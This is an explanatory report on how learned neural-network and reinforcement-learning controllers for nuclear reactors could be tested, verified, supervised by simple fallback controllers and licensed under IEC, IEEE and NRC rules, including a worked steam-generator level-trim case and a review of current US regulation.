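*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Some nuclear regulators doubt that anyone can yet quantify an AI system's failure probability.

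### A proposed licensing test

In *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim and Lim (2025) propose testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of difficult scenarios, rather than estimating a failure probability. The pass marks are chosen in advance, and missing any one of them disqualifies the controller. Each scenario runs only once because the simulation contains no random events, so a repeat would give the same result.

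They tried the method on a simulated pressurized-water reactor that generates 600 megawatts of electricity. The controller moves the valve that admits steam to the turbine. The eight ten-minute scenarios include steady running, gradual and sudden load increases, noisy sensors, drifting plant properties, and several disturbances together. To pass, a controller must

- spend no time outside the limits for fuel temperature, turbine speed and grid frequency
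- let the turbine exceed its normal speed by no more than 5%
- follow the requested load closely enough, with an average error of about 2.5 megawatts or less
- keep a combined score for frequency error, valve movement and overshoot within its limit.

A policy trained with soft actor-critic passed all eight scenarios. A PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which uses written rules with graded categories such as "small" and "big", each failed some of the hardest ones. An automatic search had tuned both of these controllers, so they were stronger baselines than the conventional controllers in most earlier studies.

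The simulated plant was too simple for the result to support a licence. Ibrahim and Lim set the temperature feedback to zero and added no other reactivity. The steam valve therefore has no effect on the reactor's power or fuel temperature in their printed equations, so no valve command could break the fuel temperature limit. They also treated the grid as too large for one plant to influence, and it is unclear from their equations how the three controllers could have produced different grid frequencies.

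The pass mark for grid frequency was very loose, with a lower limit of 49 hertz on a grid that normally runs at 60. In a supplementary check, the median lowest frequency for every controller was between 58.9 and 59 hertz, nearly 10 hertz above the limit.

That check also conflicts with the main result. It used three random seeds (starting values for random number generation) at two power levels. The learned policy's overall score averaged 0.95 at full power but 0.78 at 80% power, below the pass mark of 0.90. Ibrahim and Lim still report that it passed at both levels. They also describe the three controllers' pass-or-fail results as uniform, although the conventional ones scored below 0.3. Their scoring formula gives at least 0.53 to any controller that meets every mark in a scenario.

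Training and testing used many of the same types of scenario. The policy practised on sensor noise, drifting plant properties and successive faults before its final test. The automatic search also tuned the conventional controllers on a fixed set of scenarios. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Even if the eight scenarios had been independent random samples, passing all of them would show, at 99% confidence, only that the failure probability was below 44%.

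A fixed test is still useful for comparing versions. After retraining, engineers could repeat the same scenarios and quickly see whether the new policy did worse than the old one in any of them. Ibrahim and Lim plan to add stuck valves, missing sensor data and physical control hardware. They also leave formal proofs and a runtime supervisor to future work.

### Proving limits on a network's output

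A test checks one input at a time. Neural-network verification uses mathematics to cover every input within a range, including values that nobody tested.

The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. If the network's inputs lie between known limits, the verifier can calculate limits for each layer of units in turn, ending with the output.

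Take a tiny network that receives the power error x, in points above the target, and returns a drum speed y in degrees per second. A negative speed turns the absorber towards the core and lowers power. The network has two units:

h₁ = max(0, 0.1x), h₂ = max(0, 0.2x), y = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the drum always turns in the power-lowering direction when x is between 1 and 2. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting the extreme values puts y between −0.3 and 0. This doesn't prove the claim, because the range includes 0, at which the drum stands still.

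The true range is −0.2 to −0.1. The calculated range is too wide because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although the two can't occur together. Splitting the input range in two narrows the calculated range. The method gives a speed between −0.2 and −0.05 for x between 1 and 1.5, and between −0.25 and −0.1 for x between 1.5 and 2. Both ranges are entirely negative, so the claim holds for every input between 1 and 2.

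Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of the Holos-Quad policy's four inputs into ten parts gives 10,000 combinations. Doing the same for the 30 inputs of Park's policy gives 10^30. Modern verifiers calculate tighter limits and split only where necessary, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case.

By 2025, leading verifiers could check some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but only for claims about a small region around a given input. Proofs about a controller and a plant interacting over time typically covered only networks with tens to a few hundred units and plant equations with no more than about a dozen variables. Ibrahim and Lim's policy, with two layers of 512 units, is above that range, and the 360-million-parameter language model that issues rod commands is far above it.

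Proofs over many time steps are harder because the uncertainty in each step carries into the next. If each step makes the calculated range of possible plant states 5% wider than it should be, the range is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. The verifier may then be unable to rule out an accident that can't happen.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ from the description. A verifier could prove that a policy turns the drums correctly for every reading in a range, but the proof would not show whether the power sensor was stuck or xenon had shifted power to one side of the core.

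The claim being proved can also be the wrong one. An engineer might prove that a controller always cuts the water supply when the pressurizer level reads high. That controller would have made the same mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island, who cut the water supply because the level read high.

Verification is most useful for narrow claims, such as a limit on how far a command can change when a reading changes slightly. Retraining also invalidates these proofs, but a computer can rerun them. If the only requirement is a maximum drum speed, a fixed limiter on the policy's output is simpler and works whatever the network returns.

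### Handing over to a simple controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s for systems whose complex software can't be fully verified. A complex controller runs the plant while a runtime supervisor monitors the plant's state. If the state reaches a calculated boundary, the supervisor disconnects the complex controller and switches to a simple one. The boundary must be set so that the simple controller has enough time and equipment to recover from any state inside it.

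Here is how to calculate the boundary for a steam generator. In the Westinghouse plants described earlier, the target level is 44% of the instrument's span and the reactor trips at 21%. All other values in this example are assumptions, including that the learned controller's worst command makes the level fall by 0.5 percentage points a second.

After the level crosses the boundary, four seconds pass before the feedwater valve starts to open, because of the time between checks, the sensor's response time and the delay in the valve drive. The valve then takes ten seconds to supply enough water to stop the fall. If the rate of fall drops steadily to zero during that time, the level falls at an average of 0.25 points a second. The supervisor must also allow for the shrink that the extra cold water causes.

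| Item | Points of instrument span |
|---|---|
| Reactor trip level | 21 |
| Fall before the valve moves, 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Fall while the valve opens, 10 × 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Shrink caused by cold feedwater | 5 |
| Allowance for sensor error | 3 |
| Handover level | 33.5 |

The supervisor must therefore hand over at 33.5%. If its designers forgot the delays and the shrink, they would set the handover at 24%. The level could then fall another 9.5 points to 14.5% and trip the reactor on the way.

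The calculation uses the worst possible rate of fall, even if the level is steady when the supervisor checks it, because the learned controller could close the valve a moment later. A fixed limit on how fast the controller can close the valve would reduce the worst rate and allow a lower boundary.

Slower equipment narrows the range of levels in which the learned controller can operate. If the valve delay and opening time both double, the handover level rises to 38%, only 6 points below the target. Small disturbances would then trigger handovers, and the conventional controller might run the plant much of the time. The supervisor also needs a rule for handing control back, such as waiting until the level has stayed near its target for ten minutes. Otherwise control could keep switching between the two.

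### What the supervisor depends on

The supervisor needs an accurate sensor. Suppose heat in the surrounding building makes the level instrument read 10 points too high. The supervisor then hands over control at a true level of 23.5%. After the expected further fall, the true level is 14%, but the instrument reads 24%, so the low-level trip doesn't act.

The simple controller also has to work in the conditions in which it takes over. The conventional Westinghouse level controller relies on flow measurements that are unreliable at low power, so it would be a weak fallback there. The simple controller also needs to start from the valve's current position, because a sudden jump in position could worsen the disturbance. Tripping the reactor may be a suitable fallback for a bad rod command, but it doesn't restore missing water.

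*Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that engineers can rigorously check it and its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities they can't determine accurately. A supervisor that compares one level with one boundary comes close to this, because its designers can inspect every line of the program and test each sensor and valve delay.

Park's safety filter is harder to check. It doesn't wait for a boundary and then switch controllers. At each step, it makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

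dh/dt + 0.5h ≥ 0

where h is the smallest remaining margin to three limits: fuel cooling, cladding temperature and the rate of power change. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a small one may shrink only slowly. At zero margin, the condition forbids any further decrease. The filter changed commands in less than 2% of time steps during steady running and about 15% during fast changes.

The filter uses a neural network that approximates the plant to predict how a command will affect the margin. The network's overall error was 2.1% on simulated data, so the protection that Park calls mathematically guaranteed holds only if the filter allows for such errors. Power must have exceeded its rate-of-change limit in the step test, which is a reason to doubt the guarantee. Park has not yet extended the work to a turbine trip or a loss of feedwater.

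A simple supervisor can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the target is one uncontrolled fall in water level per ten million hours. Engineers could aim to show that the learned controller makes a dangerous error no more than once in 1,000 hours, and that the supervisor, its sensors and the fallback together fail no more than once in 10,000 handovers:

1/1,000 per hour × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

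At 99% confidence in each claim, this takes 4,600 failure-free hours (about six months) with the learned controller and 46,000 successful handovers in tests. The direct approach would take 5,250 years. The handover claim is at the limit of the UK nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, which did not allow claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

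This estimate, like the earlier one for the protection system, assumes that the two parts fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because joint failures are too rare to measure.

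A shared sensor can easily break this assumption. If 1 in 100 of the controller's dangerous errors comes from a false level reading that also makes the supervisor fail, the combined failure rate is at least one per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target. A separate measurement, such as the difference between steam flow and feedwater flow, could reveal many of these errors at high power. At low power, where the flow readings are poor, the supervisor would need another independent measurement, or the plant would have to keep the learned controller off.

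## What would safety standards demand before it was connected?

The requirements depend mainly on the trained network's job, which could be to advise operators, adjust a feedwater valve or trip the reactor. In a protection system, the network would have trouble meeting several long-standing rules. As an ordinary controller with limited authority, it would face fewer of them, and the plant's owner would mostly have to show that the safety analysis still covered the worst thing the network could do.

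### Sorting functions by importance

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the main international standards for nuclear instruments and controls. IEC 61226 (IEC, 2020) sets out a method that starts with functions, such as shutting down the reactor or holding a water level. Engineers put each function in a category according to its importance to safety. The category determines the class of the equipment, which determines how reliable and how thoroughly qualified the equipment must be. Category A is the highest and includes the reactor trip. Ordinary control loops usually fall in category B or C, depending partly on what else would keep the variable within the range that the safety analysis assumes.

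A system that performs several functions must meet the requirements of the highest category among them, as IEC (2026) notes in the scope of its standard for category A software. If engineers ran a learned level controller on the same computer as a reactor trip, the learned software would fall under the rules for the trip, which is a strong practical reason to give the controller a separate computer.

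US practice mainly divides equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. The NRC places safety-related systems within a wider group that is "important to safety". The regulations for reactor licences, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, define the components that matter most by three functions: keeping the reactor coolant boundary intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, and preventing or limiting accidents that could give people off the site a large dose. A normal feedwater controller is usually outside this group because the safety analysis relies on the trip and emergency feedwater, but its failure can still start an accident that those systems have to stop.

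| Job of the trained network | Usual classification | What the owner mainly has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advises operators | Not safety-related; low or no IEC category | The safety analysis doesn't rely on the advice |
| Adjusts a control loop | Not safety-related; IEC category B or C | Its worst failure stays within the events already analysed and leaves protection intact |
| Trips the reactor or starts emergency cooling | Safety-related; IEC category A | The whole system meets the criteria for redundancy, independence, predictable behaviour and software quality |

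An advisory program can move up this scale without any change to its software. For example, if an emergency procedure required operators to start a pump when the program recommended it, and the safety analysis assumed they would do so, the program would become part of the plant's protection.

### The General Design Criteria

The broadest US rules are the General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to the reactor licensing regulations. They set minimum requirements for water-cooled power plants like those already licensed, and serve as guidance for other types. Criteria 20 to 25 cover the protection system.

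Criterion 20 requires the reactor's protection system to act automatically to keep fuel within its design limits during disturbances expected in the plant's lifetime. The system must also detect accidents and start the safety equipment. Under criterion 21, no single failure may disable protection, and technicians must be able to test the system while the reactor runs. Criterion 22 requires the redundant channels to keep working through accidents, natural hazards and maintenance, and to use different designs or principles of operation where practical.

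Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or becomes disconnected. Designers could meet this requirement by connecting a trained network's output to a relay that trips the reactor when the computer stops. But the relay wouldn't help if the computer kept running and the network wrongly calculated that no trip was needed.

Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control systems. If any single control component, or any single component that both systems share, fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. This is the easiest criterion to apply to a learned controller, because it doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions. Engineers list every sensor, cable, computer and valve that the controller can affect,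 and check that the protection system would still meet those requirements if any of them were lost or misused.

Criterion 25, as the NRC summarizes it, requires the protection system to keep fuel within its design limits after a single malfunction of the reactivity control system. With a learned controller, it is hard to decide what counts as a single malfunction, because one wrong output can move several rods or drums in different ways. Read cautiously, the criterion requires the analysis to assume that everything one policy commands can go wrong at once, and to cover the worst combination.

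Criterion 26 calls for two independent reactivity control systems that work on different principles. In a pressurized-water reactor, these are the control rods and the dissolved boron. A learned policy that coordinated the two would put both under one program. This wouldn't automatically break the rule, because a reactor trip would still drop the rods, but designers would have to show that one software fault couldn't leave both systems unable to do their jobs.

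Criterion 28 limits how much reactivity the control systems can add, and how quickly, so that an accident can't seriously damage the coolant boundary or prevent cooling of the core. Such limits hold for any policy, so engineers can bound a controller's worst error without understanding its network. If the equipment allowed a controller to add no more than 0.001 of reactivity in total, its worst error in the earlier light-water example would be the slow rise in which power takes 69 seconds to grow by a factor of e. The criterion also lists adding cold water among the reactivity accidents to consider, so it's relevant to feedwater as well as to rods.

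### Standards for equipment and software

IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns these broad criteria into design requirements for safety systems. Which edition applies to a US plant depends on its licensing date, and some older plants still use the standard's predecessor, IEEE 279. On December 19, 2025, the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition to its regulations, which already included the 1991 edition (Federal Register, 2025). The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide from the same month, explains how the staff would apply the 2018 edition. Such guides aren't binding, so applicants can use another method if they give the NRC enough information to check that it meets the regulations.

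Several IEEE 603 requirements apply to a learned controller even when it is alongside the safety system rather than part of it. Once a protective action has started, it must continue to completion, and only deliberate action by an operator can return the system to normal. A learned controller therefore couldn't be allowed to throttle emergency injection in response to a water level that looked high.

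Another requirement covers the sensors that control and protection share. If one event can both create a need for protection and disable the channels meant to provide it, the design needs other channels or equipment that the event can't affect. Many Westinghouse plants reduce the problem by sending the controller the middle of three water-level readings. If the readings are 44%, 45% and a false 80%, the controller receives 45%. If it received their average, 56%, it would cut the water supply.

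Data links between the systems need the same care. The draft guide warns that connections can spread faults and that complexity makes such hazards harder to find. One approach the staff accepts for controlling access is a hardware device that passes data in only one direction. With such a device, a learned controller could read signals from the protection system without having any electronic path back into it.

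A companion standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, covers computers and other programmable devices in safety systems. The NRC has endorsed the 2016 edition with clarifications, and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Approvals* lists a revised edition approved in 2026.

The international equivalent of this pair is also changing. IEC (2026) published the third edition of IEC 61513 in June, replacing the 2011 edition. It covers the whole life of a plant's instrument and control systems, from working out requirements to keeping equipment qualified after modifications. The standard for category A software, IEC 60880, dates from 2006 and covers every stage of producing highly reliable software, from requirements to operation (IEC, 2006). A joint edition with IEEE had reached the final-draft stage by early 2026.

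Software that performs only category B and C functions comes under a different standard, IEC 62138. A learned feedwater controller running on its own computer would normally fall under this standard. Studies that judge learned controllers by the rules for reactor trips therefore often apply a stricter test than an ordinary control loop must pass.

### One fault in every copy

Redundant channels that run identical software all contain the same mistakes. The problem of shared faults is older than digital protection systems. The Atomic Energy Commission's original *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* listed the simultaneous failure of redundant parts among the subjects that needed further work.

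The NRC has had a policy on common-cause failure in digital systems since 1993. Applicants must assess whether a shared fault could defeat the plant's layers of defence, and analyse the accidents in which it would matter. If the fault could disable a safety function, the traditional remedy is diversity, which means providing another way to perform the function, one the same fault is unlikely to affect. The policy also calls for control-room displays and manual controls, independent of the suspect software, for the most important safety functions.

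The Commission has since made this policy more flexible. According to the draft guide, applicants can now use risk analysis more widely and propose preventive measures and design techniques other than diversity. A finding that a shared failure is very unlikely, or would have minor consequences, can count in an applicant's favour, but the staff judges each case separately.

If a trained network wrongly classified an unusual combination of pressure and level as normal, four copies of it would all make that error at the same moment, and voting among them would not catch it. Training four networks from different random starting points would help only a little if they learned from the same simulator, because none would have learned about anything the simulator left out. A conventional trip with a fixed limit is a much more convincing second method because it doesn't share the networks' training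 data, simulator or way of making decisions.

US law already requires this kind of diversity for one set of events. Section 50.62 in the eCFR, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, covers expected disturbances followed by a failure of the reactor trip. The NRC adopted it in 1984, the year after both trip breakers failed at Salem. It requires every pressurized-water reactor to have equipment, different from the trip system, that automatically starts the emergency feedwater to the steam generators. A learned controller that could block or mislead both this equipment and the trip would defeat the rule's purpose.

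### Reliability bands

IEC 61508, the general safety standard mentioned earlier, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The middle column of the table covers functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the last column covers those it needs more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
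| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Nuclear plants mostly follow their own standards instead of using these levels directly, but the levels are useful for interpreting reliability claims. The usual limit on the reliability claimed for a single software-based safety system is about one failure in 10,000 demands, the figure in the UK guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite. This is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A safety case that needs a lower probability of failure has to include a second, different system, however good the software appears.

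Suppose a plant's safety case allows one unprotected event in 100,000 years, and its controller causes one demand a year. The protection would have to fail less than once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times better than the limit for one software system. The designers could add a different protection system or show that the controller causes a demand only once in ten years.

IEC 61508 also limits the second approach. If a control system isn't itself classed as safety-related, nobody may claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Demonstrating even that rate at 99% confidence would take 52 years of failure-free running. Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure a year at the same confidence would take 4.6 years, or less if the running time is spread across several similar plants.

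IEC 61508's treatment of machine learning is about to change, but the second edition, from 2010, still applies. Its tables of software techniques advise against artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. According to IEC (2026), voting on Part 1 of the new edition is due to close on November 13, 2026, and the revised scope clarifies the position of AI.

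A draft standard published by BSI, the British standards body, divides software into technology classes. The standard would apply on its own to class I, which existing safety methods can handle, but would apply to class II only together with a separate technical specification for AI. It would not cover class III, for which no adequate methods are known. A trained reactor controller's class would depend on its design and the evidence for it, and a small fixed network would be more likely than a language model to qualify for a lower class.

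### Where a trained network fits

Ibrahim and Lim, who proposed the licensing test with fixed scenarios, state that today's reinforcement learning controllers can't be licensed under current nuclear regulations. That is reasonable for a network in a protection system, but too broad for one that adjusts an ordinary control loop. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute's review for the NRC found the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI as well as for other software, though they might need supplements.

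Traceability is the requirement that learned controllers fit worst. In conventional safety software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and can find a reason for every line. The code that runs a network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour comes from its fitted numbers, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "add feedwater when steam demand rises". Engineers can instead trace requirements to the reward, the training scenarios and the tests. Ibrahim and Lim also record the controller's actions and estimate which measurements influenced them. This helps to explain a particular action but doesn't show that the network meets a requirement under all conditions.

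Code review has a similar gap. Reviewers can check the program that runs the network and, with more effort, the training program and the simulator. But they would learn nothing about what Ibrahim and Lim's policy does by reading the roughly 262,000 fitted numbers between its two main layers.

A neural network can meet the requirement for deterministic behaviour if it is fixed and its random choices are turned off. The NRC's draft guide explains "predictable and repeatable" in IEEE 603 as meaning that the same inputs must always produce the same outputs, at times that engineers can define in advance. A fixed network does the same calculation at every step, so its running time is easier to bound than that of model predictive control, whose optimizer may need more steps for difficult cases. A policy that keeps learning on the plant fails the requirement because its response to the same reading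 can change over time.

A network that always gives the same output for the same reading can still be hard to predict, because it can respond very differently to two nearly identical readings. The draft guide also refers to known relationships among the states of the system. This criterion is harder to meet when engineers can calculate the network's response to any reading but can't describe its rule in general terms.

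NRC review guidance allows designers to exclude common-cause software failure from consideration if a device is simple enough to test with every combination of inputs and internal states. A trip switch that reads one 12-bit signal has only 4,096 possible inputs. A network without memory that reads three such signals has 4,096³, or about 69 billion. A computer could try them all in 19 hours at a million per second.

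A level controller would probably also need earlier readings to cope with shrink and swell. Adding one earlier value of each signal would raise the number of combinations to 4,096⁶, and the same test would take about 150 million years. A computer could easily check that each output stayed within a permitted range, but not that it was the best action during a swell.

Configuration control, the practice of recording exactly which version is installed and approving every change, works well for trained networks because a network is a file, and a digital fingerprint of the file reveals a change to even one number. The record also has to include the training data, reward, simulator version and software libraries, or nobody will be able to reproduce the network later. Retraining creates a new version, so the owner has to treat it as a design change.

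The Southwest Research Institute added that fail-safe designs for AI should actively detect inputs very different from the training data, recognise abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. Conventional software needs these protections less often. A supervisory program outside the network can provide much of this protection, and engineers can write it as ordinary software that meets the traditional requirements. For AI in safety systems, the institute also expected tests before operation to cover software malfunctions.

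### A worked case: trimming steam-generator level

A Westinghouse plant could keep its conventional level controller and add a learned policy to handle shrink and swell better. The policy would make a small correction, or trim, to the conventional controller's feedwater flow demand. This is one of the more plausible uses because the conventional loop remains in control and the worst error is easy to limit.

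In this example, the trim can't exceed 2% of full feedwater flow in either direction or change by more than 0.1% of full flow a second. A shortage of 1% makes the level fall by 0.03 points of the instrument span a second. These numbers are illustrative, and a real plant would need its own. In the list below, "rule" means a US regulation, or a standard the regulations adopt, already requires the step. "Inference" means the step follows from the evidence and engineering principles, but no general rule prescribes it for this class of controller.

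1. Analyse the hazards before training starts. The analysis should cover a trim that is too high, too low, stuck, late or oscillating, and one that acts on every steam generator at once. Safety analyses for older plants typically assume that one feedwater valve opens fully by mistake. A policy that trimmed all the generators could cause a different event, with more cooling of the reactor's water and a larger rise in reactivity. Under section 50.59 of the licensing regulations, the owner has to evaluate such a change, and needs the NRC's approval first if it could produce a malfunction with a different result from those already evaluated. (Rule for evaluating the change; inference for doing it before training.)

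2. Limit the range and speed of the trim outside the network, with a short conventional program or an electronic limiter. At the full 2% shortage, the level falls by 0.06 points a second. It would take more than six minutes to drop from 44% to the trip at 21%, even if the conventional controller did nothing. In the earlier handover calculation, the lower rate of fall would move the boundary from 33.5% down to about 29.5%. The speed limit matters because a small signal can still cause trouble by reversing in rhythm with the loop. Here a full swing from one extreme to the other takes 40 seconds, and repeated swings would move the level by about 1.2 points if the conventional loop didn't amplify them. Engineers would have to check whether it does. (Inference; criterion 28 sets limits for reactivity control systems, and a feedwater trim affects reactivity only indirectly.)

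3. Keep the trip independent. The low-level trip, the emergency feedwater and the separate equipment that section 50.62 requires must all work without the learned controller, and it must have no means of changing their limits or blocking their signals. If it uses level sensors that belong to the protection system, the design has to satisfy the rules on shared sensors, for example by using the middle of three readings. Isolation between the systems must stop an electrical or data fault from travelling back. (Rule, from criteria 20 and 24, IEEE 603 and section 50.62.)

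4. Provide a fallback that is already running. The conventional controller should calculate its own flow request at all times, so that removing the trim requires no switch to a different program. When the supervisor rejects the policy, the trim should return to zero at its limited speed, which takes at most 20 seconds, because a sudden jump in cold feedwater could itself cause shrink. Operators also need a simple switch that does the same thing. The study that added a learned signal to a PID loop supports this arrangement, since its conventional loop kept the system stable when the signal disappeared or stuck. (Inference.)

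5. Inject faults into a simulator connected to the real control hardware. The list should include a frozen level, a false high level from a hot reference column, a missing flow signal, a slow valve, a stuck valve, excess network traffic like that at Browns Ferry, and a restart of a connected computer like that at Hatch. Ten faults at five power levels, with three positions of the trim and four moments during a load change, make 600 runs. At ten minutes each, they take 100 hours. Testing every pair of faults takes 2,700 runs and 450 hours, which is still practical. The faults should include some that the training left out, because a policy may have learned to handle only the ones it practised. (Inference for a controller outside the safety system. For a safety system, testing is a rule, but the choice of AI-specific faults remains open.)

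6. Run the policy on the plant without letting it move anything. It receives live measurements and records the trim it would have requested, while the conventional controller does all the work. This can reveal bad signals, timing problems and unfamiliar inputs. It can't show that the loop is stable with the policy connected, because the water level never responds to the policy's requests. An 18-month fuel cycle contains about 13,000 hours, but most of them are uneventful. With one load change a week, the cycle would supply only 78 useful tests. Even if the policy responded well to all of them, the owner could claim with 99% confidence only that it would mishandle fewer than about 6% of similar changes. (Inference.)

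7. Increase its authority in stages. The policy could start with a trim of 0.5% on one steam generator at steady high power, then move to 1%, and then to 2% during planned load changes. The other generators could follow one at a time, provided the hazard analysis covers a fault in all of them together. It should stay off at low power, where the flow measurements are unreliable. Each stage needs written conditions for moving to the next, including a minimum number of disturbances as well as a minimum number of hours. Without a minimum number of disturbances, a quiet month could earn the policy more authority without testing it. (Inference.)

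8. Freeze the version. The policy must not learn while it controls the plant, and the installed file must match the one that went through the tests. The control computer can check the file's fingerprint each time it starts and leave the trim at zero if it differs. Any retraining means repeating the fault tests, running the new version without actuation, and starting again at the smallest trim. The NRC's quality rules require formal control of design changes to safety-related equipment, and section 50.59 applies to many changes outside that group. Neither specifies how much of the work a retrained network has to repeat. (Rule for controlling and evaluating changes; inference for the ban on learning in service and for the repeated stages.)

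9. Decide beforehand when to withdraw it. Reasonable triggers would be one trim in the wrong direction during a swell, two automatic removals in a month, or a trim that spends more than 5% of its time at a limit. The last would suggest that the policy was compensating for a worn valve or a drifting sensor, which maintenance staff should find and fix. US plants already have to monitor the performance of equipment outside the safety systems if its failure could cause a reactor trip, under section 50.65 of the licensing regulations. Feedwater control normally qualifies. The specific triggers are for the owner to choose, preferably before anyone has an interest in keeping the controller connected. (Rule for monitoring; inference for the triggers.)

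## What do regulators and operators permit today, and what do critics say?

US rules don't ban learned controllers by name, but they don't set out how an owner could get one approved. Plants already use machine learning to search documents and sort reports, but there appears to be no public record of a commercial power reactor in which a learned policy moves the rods or valves. Most of the public argument is about how quickly regulators should license new reactors, which affects learned control only indirectly.

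### Who may move the controls

Under Section 50.54 of the US licensing regulations, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. The main exception is for supervised trainees. The regulations define "controls" as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power.

This rule applies to people, and automatic equipment has moved control rods in Westinghouse plants for decades with licensed operators in charge. A learned policy would probably count as automatic equipment too, so the rule wouldn't exclude it, and the operators would remain responsible for the plant. The same section requires an operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, so the control room can't be left unattended then, whatever software the plant uses.

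A feedwater valve is a less clear case because it changes reactivity only through the temperature of the reactor's water. Section 50.54 requires the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls to operate equipment like this. In the worked case of the steam-generator trim, the operator would presumably have to agree to switch the policy on but would not have to approve each correction.

The rule causes more difficulty when a grid dispatcher wants to change a reactor's power remotely. The dispatcher has no reactor operator's licence, so a direct link from the grid's computers to the control rods could amount to letting an unlicensed person move them.

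### What Part 53 allows

Part 53 is a newer, optional licensing route for commercial reactors of any type, and it deals with load following explicitly. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, it keeps the ban on unlicensed people at the controls. It permits load following if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation:

- an automatic protection system with stricter limits than the ones the plant otherwise relies on for protection
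- an automated control system
- a licensed operator.

The provision doesn't specify how the automated control system must make decisions, so a learned program could in principle do this. But if one policy both followed the grid's demands and decided which to refuse, a single error could affect both jobs. A policy trained without any examples of a large xenon build-up might accept a demand it should refuse and then handle the power change badly. Stricter fixed limits are a better choice because they don't depend on the policy. The Westinghouse block on rod withdrawal, which acts before power reaches the trip limit, works on a similar principle.

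Part 53 also requires a licensed person to monitor the plant while anyone operates other equipment that may affect reactivity, but it lifts this requirement during load following. If the plant has to depart from a licence condition in an emergency to protect the public, a suitably licensed or certified person must approve the departure, so a learned controller could not make that decision by itself.

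Staffing depends on the design. The law firm Perkins Coie describes self-reliant-mitigation facilities, whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone employed to work the controls at such a plant holds a general licence as long as they observe the licence's restrictions, so the NRC doesn't license each operator individually. Pillsbury, another law firm, compares these operators to airline pilots, who qualify on a type of aircraft. It also says Part 53 accounts for remote work and smaller staffs.

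These provisions make remote supervision easier to propose, but they don't lower the standard of evidence for a learned controller. The controller could even disqualify a plant from the category, because if the controller's worst error required an operator to step in, the plant would be relying on human action.

Supporters think the lighter operator rules are overdue. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main source of cost for smaller or more autonomous plants. The earlier estimate of staffing costs for a 5-megawatt microreactor supports this.

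### The gap assessment

In October 2024, the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute study of whether NRC rules could accommodate AI. For each regulatory guide, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave reviewers enough help to evaluate it. The NRC says the study covered more than 500 guides. The study found potential gaps in 71 of them, or at most 14%. Nuclear Engineering International lists the eight groups into which the gaps fall.

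| Group | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does something AI could do |
| Special computations | Too little guidance for judging results that AI calculates |
| Testing before operation | AI may need extra tests, including cybersecurity tests outside safety systems |
| Control-room habitability | With no crew present, the guidance might need to focus on protecting equipment |
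| Periodic testing and monitoring | The guide assumes that people do the routine checks; this is the largest group |
| Safety-related software | Adequate for AI, but may need supplements |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Unclear whether operators should train on controls that AI runs, or need a handover switch |

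The question about handover switches matters a lot for a learned controller, because the fallback in the worked case depends on operators being able to remove the policy quickly.

The regulations are more flexible than the guides, since most require an action without specifying that a person must do it. However, they require physics-based models for two kinds of calculation, the performance of emergency core cooling and the resistance of metal to fracture. An owner therefore couldn't simply replace the approved cooling analysis with a neural network trained on simulator results.

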